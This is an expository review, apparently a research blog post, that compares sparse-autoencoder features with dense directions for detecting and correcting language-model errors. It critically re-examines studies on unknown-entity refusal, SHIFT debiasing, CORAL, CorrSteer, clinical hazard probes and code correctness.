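To find a general feature for unknown entities, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. They found a feature for known entities the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine",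 so it doesn't respond only to rare words.

They then steered the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the question. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a birth date for a fictitious player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

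These edits were about twice the length of the residual stream vector. If the added direction is roughly perpendicular to the original contents, the next normalisation step shrinks those contents to $1/\sqrt{1 + 2^2}$, or 45%, of their usual size. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also steered with ten random features at the same strength as a control. In a second experiment, they changed the model's weights, rather than adding a direction, so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals dropped sharply.

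That drop is a reason for caution about silencing units that are more active on wrong answers. The unknown-entity feature is such a unit because Ferrando and colleagues defined unknown entities by the model's wrong answers. But it seems to help prevent errors, since silencing it removes refusals and presumably leaves more invented answers. The useful edit is therefore to amplify it.

The near-100% refusal rate doesn't show that amplifying the feature does more good than harm, because every question in that test was about an unknown entity, and a model that refused everything would also score 100%. The edit replaced invented answers with refusals, but it also made Gemma refuse to say where LeBron James was born, which it had answered correctly without the edit. The experiment didn't measure how often the edit disrupts answers about known entities.

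Adding the same amount to the feature on every question also discards its selectivity. Multiplying its existing activation would leave the model unchanged whenever the feature is inactive. Suppose a model invents 100 answers about unknown entities and gives 300 right answers about known ones, and amplifying an active feature always causes a refusal. With the example feature above, the edit would prevent 80 invented answers and lose 30 right ones. Plain accuracy would reflect only the 30 lost answers, because it scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

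The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, early attention heads gather an entity's name into its last token, and later heads fetch attributes from there. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend much more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered this attention even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity feature raised it.

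This suggests a way to correct failed recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common in strong models. If the model has the fact but its attention heads don't retrieve it, increasing attention to the entity's name might produce the right answer. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this. The best candidates would be entities for which the model gets some attributes right and others wrong, but the study discarded many of these.

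Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. They compared activations just before the answer and chose the feature that worked most consistently across types of entity. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, one feature predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. Assuming normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to an effect size of about 0.9, which is high for a single unit. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. They used it to detect errors, not to correct answers.

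These experiments used random features and random directions as controls. Without a neuron baseline, or a dense direction fitted to the same entities, we can't tell whether sparse features were necessary. Two results from Llama 3.1 8B hint that they might have been. Gao and colleagues' neurons were weak detectors of errors about invented entities, and Ferrando and colleagues found entity-recognition features. But Gao and colleagues chose their neurons using trivia questions, while Ferrando and colleagues' search targeted unknown entities. A fair comparison would run the same search on neurons.

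### How a familiar name switches off refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a possible circuit behind this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward neurons. They then traced which features raise or lower others on a single prompt, and tested the resulting hypotheses by editing the original model.

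On this account, refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates on any prompt formatted as a user's question to an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known entities and known answers inhibit it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises because no known-entity features are active to inhibit the group. When asked about Michael Jordan, those features suppress the group and the model answers "Basketball".

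Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the right answer. But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model refuse. The edits also generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

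The most relevant example is an error that occurred without any edit to the model. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually produced a refusal. The error probably occurred because the model recognised the name without knowing the answer.

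That fits the earlier example of a hypothetical neuron that tracks how familiar a name is, where errors occur in the middle of its range. It also suggests a more careful edit, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the known-entity signal. If the signal were 3 for Karpathy and 10 for Jordan, subtracting 3 would remove it for Karpathy and leave most of it for Jordan. Nobody has tested this on a large set of questions, and one prompt can't show how many right answers such an edit would disrupt. Even when the edit works, the model declines to answer instead of naming a paper that Karpathy wrote.

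A model can also treat an entity as familiar and still give a false answer about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends this work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering also worked on this wrong answer. Pushing the Arabic features to three or more times their usual range produced words in German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch, a clear sign of disruption.

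Lindsey and colleagues did not compare features with neurons in their case studies of refusal. Arora and colleagues later revisited Lindsey and colleagues' example about the capital of Texas and found 23 ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features. Editing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. A transcoder may therefore not be essential for finding the refusal circuit either, although that would need its own test.

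### A classifier that relies on gender

The most direct comparison of neurons and sparse features comes from an experiment on a biased classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

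Their method, called SHIFT, removes the unwanted cue without any labels that distinguish it from the intended one. They first estimate how much setting each sparse feature to zero would change the classifier's loss:

$$\text{IE}_j = m(x \mid f_j = 0) - m(x)$$

where $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. This left 67 influential features. A person then examined the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. The last step sets those 55 to zero and, optionally, retrains the classifier on the same biased data.

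Marks and colleagues had planned to do the same with neurons, but almost none were interpretable, so a person couldn't decide which to remove. They instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. This gave the neuron method an advantage over SHIFT, which never uses that data's labels.

The first three columns are the published accuracies, in percent. The gender column measures how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Let $A$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and $C$ the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second group, the output matches the person's gender exactly when it gets the profession wrong, so profession accuracy is $P = (A + C)/2$ and gender accuracy is $G = (A + 1 - C)/2$. Solving these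 gives $A = P + G - \tfrac12$ and $C = P - G + \tfrac12$.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Fits the pattern ($A$) | Goes against it ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Probe on concept vectors | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
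| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Editing features with SHIFT was clearly better at removing the bias than removing neurons, but it did more harm. SHIFT corrected a net 60% of the biographies that go against the pattern and disrupted a net 7% of those that fit it. Removing neurons corrected 28% and disrupted less than 1%.

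Which edit gives the higher overall accuracy therefore depends on the data. SHIFT without retraining beats the unedited classifier only if more than about 10% of the biographies go against the pattern, and it beats the neuron edit only above about 16%. For someone who wants the classifier to treat female professors fairly, the worst-group figure matters more, and SHIFT wins easily. (The worst-group figure for features chosen with balanced labels looks wrong. With four equal groups, an accuracy of 62.9% in one would require more than 100% in another.)

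Removing 55 features and 55 neurons may not be a fair comparison, because removing one feature can change many entries of an activation vector at once. The word "neuron" is also misleading here, because Marks and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of the model's activation vectors, whether or not a non-linear function precedes it. Their features came from the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers and from the residual stream, so the neuron results don't cover the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. Hidden units did much better in Arora and colleagues' test on verb agreement, but the biased classifier still lacks such a baseline.

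In the same group's later experiment with Gemma-2-2B, removing features again worked better than removing neurons, but it was much more disruptive. By the same calculation, SHIFT raised accuracy on biographies that go against the pattern from 35.8% to 74.5%, and lowered it on the rest from 99.6% to 77.5%. Retraining the classifier brought the two figures to 92.6% and 97.4%. Removing neurons made the bias slightly worse.

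A later re-test casts doubt on how much we can learn about sparse features from the task. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* divides the 55 features in Pythia-70M into 10 that come directly from the word vectors, before the first layer, and 45 from later in the model.

| Change | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 |
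| Only the 10 word-vector features removed | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 removed | 84 | 58.5 |
| Gendered words deleted from the text, classifier trained on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training text worked as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it requires no dictionary. With a classifier on layer 4, as in the original experiment, deletion gave an accuracy of only 86.5%. For another model, a classifier on the word vectors alone reached 92.7% after the same deletion. The cue that SHIFT removed consisted mostly of a few words that a person could have listed in advance.

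The re-test's conclusion is that the dataset is too simple, not that SHIFT is a bad method. According to the same post, follow-up studies from 2025 and the benchmark SAEBench found promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings, such as separating a review's sentiment from the type of product. A harder and more useful case would be a reward model (which scores answers during training) that confuses correct answers with flattering ones. No list of words would separate those two, but a person reading sparse features might notice the problem without knowing about it beforehand. The neuron version of SHIFT couldn't do this at all.

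### Wrong steps in a chain of reasoning

The cause of a wrong step in a chain of reasoning may be hard to identify, even though the step itself is easy to point to. In the workshop paper *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) evaluate sparse-autoencoder activations to see how particular units contribute to logical inconsistencies, false facts and arithmetic mistakes in step-by-step solutions. They present this as an initial step, and their abstract mentions no attempt to correct the errors and no comparison with the original model's neurons.

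*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation (2026)* uses a dictionary that describes whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. A small non-linear network trained on these features predicted whether a step was correct, with accuracy at least 10% higher than always guessing the more common label. If 80% of the steps are correct, for example, always guessing "correct" is 80% accurate but detects no errors.

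The sparse features also predicted errors better than the dense vectors they were computed from. Since a dictionary adds no information, it must have made the existing information easier for the classifier to use. This is an advantage for detection, but the experiment did not involve editing the model. The same features predict the length of a step, and longer steps may contain more mistakes, so part of the signal could be length.

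Experiments that edit reasoning features have mostly shown disruption. *Thinking vs. NoThinking (2026)* suppresses the three features with the highest total activation in a reasoning model. Mathematical notation became much rarer, and the model almost never put its final answer in the required box. The paper interprets this to mean that the same features support both reasoning and formatting. The suppression may instead have caused general damage, because removing the most active features takes a great deal out of the model's activations. Suppressing other features with similar total activation would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a score that counts only boxed answers would fall to near zero even if the reasoning were intact.

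*Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1* comes closer to a mechanism for correction. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model that often detects and corrects its own mistakes. Suppressing one direction in contexts that contain a mistake made R1 fail to correct it. This mainly changed outputs that would have begun with "Wait", so the direction might control only that word. According to the post, a general correction mechanism would also act mainly through that word, because nearly all natural self-corrections begin with some form of it.

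That argument makes a general mechanism possible but doesn't rule out the narrow one. If the model can hardly begin a correction without "Wait", suppressing the word alone would also prevent corrections. A more informative test would be whether suppression also prevents corrections that begin with other words, such as "Actually" or "Let me check".

Suppressing the direction stops the model from fixing mistakes it would otherwise have corrected, so a more useful experiment for repair would amplify it. The experiment should do this both after mistakes the model normally leaves uncorrected and after correct steps. More checking would help only if the model can get the step right on a second attempt, and it might also lead the model to abandon correct steps.

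## Sparse features and dense directions for answer correctness in general

The experiments on unknown entities and gendered biographies each targeted one cause of error. Most wrong answers have no identified cause, so a more ambitious approach is to look for a signal that an answer is right, whatever the question, and strengthen it.

The usual edit adds the same vector to the activations on every question. This vector can't encode the right answer, which may be B on one question and D on the next. It can only help indirectly, for example by making the model retrieve facts more reliably or answer in the required format. Or it might simply make the model more confident in the answer it would have given anyway. A probe that scores each candidate answer separately doesn't have this limitation, because its output differs between candidates.

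### A probe that reweights the options

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a probe of this kind on multiple-choice questions. They run the model once for each option and average one layer's residual stream over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts how far the model's probability for that option, $p_j$, is from the ideal:

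$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They shift the predictions so that they sum to zero, which gives $\tilde r_j$, and correct the probabilities:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma\,\tilde r_k,\ 0)}$$

A strength of $\gamma = 1$ worked best. Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the second option is right. If the shifted predictions are −0.10, +0.12, 0 and −0.02, the corrected probabilities are 0.30, 0.47, 0.15 and 0.08, and the answer changes from wrong to right.

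Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 8,400 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They trained another on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and the reading test RACE, and applied it unchanged to four other benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the correction.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 |
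| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (not in training) | 61.9 → 73.5 | 64.3 → 74.4 | 54.2 → 63.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 |
| HellaSwag (not in training) | 81.2 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 81.4 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| Math-MC (not in training) | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 |

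Accuracy rose in every case, even on benchmarks the probe was not trained on. The probe also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On MMLU, Mistral's expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, fell from 18.5 to 3.3 points.

The gains vary widely, though, from 10 to 17 points on RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA to between 0.3 and 5.6 on the other four. The starting scores on the first three are suspiciously low. Qwen, for example, gets 85% on CommonsenseQA but only 58% on RACE. The scoring is one possible reason. If the test software compares the probabilities of the options' full texts, it penalizes right answers with long or unusual wording, and a probe could learn to correct for that without detecting anything about truth. The gain of 1 to 3 points on MMLU is probably a better guide to how much the probe detects about correctness itself.

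Miao and colleagues describe their method as steering, but the probe only changes the model's output probabilities after they are computed, without editing any activation. The results therefore show that the probe can read information from the layer about which option is right, beyond what the output probabilities express. They don't establish whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction would make the model choose that option.

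### Sparse features that do little alone

To find out whether a few sparse features carry the signal, Miao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They chose 300 features by how often each was active and how strongly it correlated with correctness, then ablated them one at a time. Ablating a feature changed the calibration error by 0.0125 percentage points on average, and by between −0.005 and +0.028 points for the middle half of the features.

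Each of these effects is negligible on its own, but if they added up, removing all 300 features would change the calibration error by about 3.75 points. A diffuse signal would behave this way, so we can't tell from single ablations whether the features matter together.

The next experiment did combine features. Miao and colleagues selected the ones whose ablation had made accuracy or calibration worse, and amplified 50 to 300 of them at once. This brought no improvement. With 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 points, or about 3 questions in 2,800, and the calibration error rose by 0.14 points. But the formula for this edit may have made it very weak:

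$$x' = x + \gamma \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, f_j\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} w_j = 1$$

(This omits a rescaling of each coordinate.) Because the weights $w_j$ sum to one, amplifying 128 features at strength 1 raises each active feature by less than 1% on average. An effect close to zero is therefore unsurprising unless $\gamma$ was large.

Miao and colleagues conclude that correctness is a distributed property that only a supervised probe can aggregate. Their measurements on attention heads support the claim that it is distributed. They trained a separate probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 heads, and none explained more than 8.5% of the variance in $r_j$. The best 48 heads accounted for only 16% of the summed explanatory power, so no small group stands out.

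They also compressed the residual stream to its $k$ directions of greatest variance and found that a linear probe's predictions kept improving up to $k = 100$. This shows only that the direction the probe uses isn't among the few along which the activations vary most. They take it as evidence that the signal is spread over many directions, but a linear probe always uses a single direction, and in their main experiment it did about as well as the neural network.

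The comparison between the probe and the sparse features is also uneven, because the probe reweighted the answer options while the features had to change the model's computation. It would help to train the same kind of probe on the sparse features and let it reweight the options, and also to add the probe's direction to the residual stream and see whether the answers improve.

### Hazards that a probe detects and the model doesn't report

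The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* comes closer to a direct comparison because it edits one model with both sparse features and dense directions. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases and had to recommend urgent action where there was a hazard. It did so for 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A linear probe on its residual stream at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The study calls the difference between these two figures a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points.

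That figure is an AUROC minus a detection rate. The model also correctly reassured 84% of the harmless cases. A yes-or-no detector with these two rates has an AUROC of 0.65, so the gap between the two AUROCs is about 33 points.

The probe's score may not reflect much medical understanding either. It already reaches 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text, probably because the hazards and the harmless cases come mostly from different sources. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, and the rest are real messages about patients. A probe that detected only whether a physician had invented the case would have an AUROC of 0.83.

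The gap also depends on how the experimenters counted recommendations. They searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raises the detection rate from 45% to 73%. About half of the 79 answers counted as misses were therefore probably adequate but worded differently from the search phrases. Under the original search, an edit that changed only the wording would count as a correction.

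The table shows what the edits did by the original count.

| Edit | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections disrupted (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard features set to their average on detected hazards, layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The same features set to twice that average | 0 | 0 |
| Random features, layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense direction, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
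| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Dense direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

Editing the sparse features had no measurable effect, although 3,695 of the dictionary's 16,384 features differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases. The experimenters suggest that later layers compensated for the change. This is possible, and the dense edit did have fewer layers after it (4 after layer 23, compared with 13 after the sparse edit at layer 14). But in other models, editing one or a few sparse features at a single layer has flipped verb forms and produced refusals, so later layers don't always compensate.

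The dictionary was also poor. It was trained on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, and on average 1,455 features were active per token. With that many active at once, a single feature is unlikely to represent anything specific, and changing 20 of them might well have little effect.

Neither explanation accounts well for the random control. The method passed the activations through the dictionary and used the reconstruction. With a dictionary this weak, that step alone should change some answers. Yet none of the 144 hazards changed category under any of the three conditions, while a random direction at strength 1 changed 14. The edit may have been far too small to matter, or a fault in the set-up may have kept it from reaching the model's computation. Until someone rules out both possibilities, this result is weak evidence against sparse features.

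The sparse and dense edits also had different targets. The experimenters chose the sparse features for how well they separated hazards from harmless cases. If missed hazards activate those features about as strongly as detected ones do, setting the features to their average on detected hazards changes very little. The dense direction is the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones, so it targets the error much more directly. A fair comparison would choose sparse features by how much their activation differs between detected and missed hazards.

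At strength 10, the dense direction produced a net gain of 15 detections, one of the better results for any edit aimed at errors. There was no random control at that strength, but at strength 5 the dense direction gained 10 detections while a random one lost 6, so the choice of direction probably matters. A more serious problem is that the experimenters computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. Its effect size for separating detected from missed hazards was 0.97, but with so few cases, pure noise in about 34 independent dimensions would produce the same figure.

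The results also leave out the harmless cases. This matters because an edit that only made the model raise the alarm more often would also correct misses. Without the edit, the model correctly reassured 216 patients. If the edit turned more than 15 of those answers (7%) into false alarms, the total number of wrong answers would rise.

### Features that accompany right answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, report accuracy gains from adding sparse features. They run the model on up to 4,000 training questions, record how active each feature is while the model answers, and correlate this with whether the answer was right. The main version of the method takes the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer and adds its direction at every step of the answer:

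$$x' = x + c_j\,v_j$$

where $c_j$ is the feature's average activation on right answers. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over several random seeds. The dense direction is a difference between average activations on contrasting examples, a method known as contrastive activation addition.

| Task | No edit (%) | Sparse features (%) | Corrected | Disrupted | Dense direction (%) |
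|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.5 | 697 | 182 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 51 | 40 | 28.0 |
| Social bias, ambiguous questions | 59.5 | 62.1 | 801 | 70 | 62.4 |
| Social bias, clear questions | 75.4 | 76.5 | 341 | 124 | 76.3 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 42 | 326 | not given |

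On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the edit corrected roughly 10% of the wrong answers and disrupted roughly 2.5% of the right ones. It made nearly four times as many corrections as disruptions.

Most of these corrections probably fix the format of the answer. Gemma 2 2B often responded to MMLU questions with something other than a letter from A to D, and steering largely prevented this. On one seed, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, while restricting the output to the four letters, without steering, raised it to 55.4%. About three quarters of the gain can therefore be achieved without any information about which answer is right.

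Cho and colleagues argue against this reading. When they removed the features whose descriptions mention punctuation, code or other formatting and kept those about medicine, research or mathematics, 89% of the gain remained. But the resulting accuracy of 55.1% is slightly below what the unsteered model gets when it has to choose a letter. A feature with a medical description can also make a letter more likely as the next token.

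MMLU-Pro gives a cleaner measure because the model had to choose one of the listed options both with and without steering. The model gained half a point there, with 51 corrections and 40 disruptions. The larger Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.3 points on MMLU, with 299 corrections and 264 disruptions.

Format also explains an apparently contradictory result from Miao and colleagues, in which applying CorrSteer to DeepSeek 7B left its MMLU accuracy at 51.0%. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not answer in the wrong format and CorrSteer had no format errors to correct.

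A constant vector should do best where the same response is always right, and the results fit this. In the ambiguous questions about social bias, the right answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information. A version of CorrSteer that keeps only the features that help on validation questions corrected 1,589 of these answers and disrupted none. On another benchmark, which consists entirely of harmful requests and counts refusals as successes, steering raised the average score from 47% to 74%. In a separate test of steering strength, the normal setting also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 22%.

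Steering brought no improvement on SimpleQA, the benchmark closest to the factual errors that started the search for hallucination neurons. Cho and colleagues conclude that their method amplifies existing behaviour and doesn't add knowledge. On GSM8K, steering disrupted far more answers than it corrected, though the results varied enormously between seeds. The researchers suggest that different steps of a solution need different edits.

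They also tested the reverse edit, which is closer to silencing error-correlated neurons. Subtracting the single feature most associated with wrong answers left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Subtracting one such feature in every layer lowered it to 49.5%, and lowered accuracy on the clear social-bias questions from 75% to 12%. The edit subtracts a fixed amount even when the feature is inactive, so it isn't quite ablation. It gives an inactive feature a negative contribution, which never happens in normal use.

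In the control, adding randomly chosen features in each layer lowered MMLU accuracy to 6%, or 29% when the model had to choose a letter. This much damage is surprising because most sparse features are inactive on most inputs, so their average activation should be close to zero, and adding so little should barely matter. Perhaps the random features got much larger coefficients than their own averages. In that case, the control shows that adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction ruins the model, which is a low standard for the selected features to beat.

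### Programs that pass their tests

An advantage of studying code is that running a program shows whether it is correct. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, had Gemma 2 2B solve short Python problems and counted a program as correct if it passed three tests. They decomposed the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. To steer the model, they used Ferrando and colleagues' separation score to find the feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones.

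Adding this feature's direction corrected 4.04% of the wrong programs and disrupted 14.66% of the right ones. The published percentages fit a test set of 272 wrong and 116 right programs, which would mean 11 corrections and 17 disruptions. The edit therefore made the model slightly worse overall, from about 30% right to 28%, partly because Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that gave the most corrections, without counting disruptions.

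The feature may have more to do with writing code than with writing correct code. It mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. When Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction, 84% of previously correct programs failed, compared with 19% for a control feature. The output often shrank to comments or to nothing. That is good evidence that the model needs the direction, but a model that writes no program fails the tests whether or not it could have solved the problem.

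They also looked for features that predict errors, and describe the best one as a reliable alarm because it has an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong programs that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The feature's precision was 0.703 and its recall 0.985. By the same counts as before, it flagged 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. Flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's. The AUROC of about 0.6 is a more accurate summary. F1 rose to 0.986 when the model sampled its words more randomly, but probably only because more of the programs were wrong.

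Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the detector predicts an error, to avoid disrupting correct programs. This is sensible in principle, since a good detector can turn a net loss into a net gain. With this detector it would make almost no difference, because all but three of the correct programs would still be steered.

They interpret the results as an asymmetry in which the model represents errors as anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness. Their evidence is that the best feature for predicting right programs has an F1 of only 0.504. But its AUROC is about 0.6, as is that of the best feature for predicting wrong programs. The F1 scores differ mainly because 70% of the programs are wrong, which gives a detector of wrong programs a large advantage on F1.

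### Sparse features compared with activation differences

The wider debate about sparse and dense steering has mostly concerned concepts rather than correctness. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) concluded from their AxBench benchmark that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if one selects the right features. The later work on labelling features with datasets supports this reply, because it made the features much better at introducing a concept into text.

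Better selection may help less with correctness. Adding a constant vector can make a model write about baseball on every prompt, because the desired change is the same each time. There may be no feature that can be used this way to make answers correct.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, sparse features and the dense direction were about equally good on MMLU and on social bias. The difference was in the side effects. On GSM8K, the dense direction disrupted 722 right answers, practically all the model had, and corrected none. It also lowered the score on harmful requests slightly, with very large variation between seeds. Sparse features therefore look safer in this study. (Some of the counts don't match the accuracies, however. On the clear social-bias questions, the dense direction disrupted 1,014 answers and corrected 612, although its average accuracy rose.)

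Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared a single sparse feature with a dense direction on mathematical word problems. The dense direction is the average difference between activations with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. Xie's candidate sparse features were those that were often among the most active with the examples but not without them.

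Adding a sparse feature at constant strength made the model repeat one word endlessly, so Xie let the strength decay. At step $t$ of the answer it is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

With $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls to 30% of its initial value after one step and to 4% after four. The edit therefore acts mainly on the first few words. The table shows accuracy in percent, counting an answer as right if the correct number appears anywhere in the output.

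| Gemma 2 model and problems | No edit | Dense direction | One sparse feature | Best single added word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") | 27.3 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 44.2 ("Since") | 48.5 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 ("First") | 69.7 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") | 80.6 |

The sparse feature did better in three of the four rows, but Xie is largely comparing opening words, which makes the result less informative. The dense direction made the 9B model start its answers with "First", and adding that word to the prompt gave almost the same accuracy on both sets of problems (58.2% and 57.4%). The sparse feature behaved like adding "to" in the 9B model and "Since" in the 2B model. The sparse results for the 9B model also use a different decay exponent for each set of problems, whichever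 worked best on that set.

Neither method was consistently better on formatting instructions. The dense direction produced valid JSON in 98% of cases, compared with 44% for the best sparse feature. For answers entirely in capitals, the sparse feature did better, with 82% against 66%. Both exceeded 90% for answers in lower case. Xie found no sparse feature that could make the model include a particular word, which makes sense because the word is different in every prompt.
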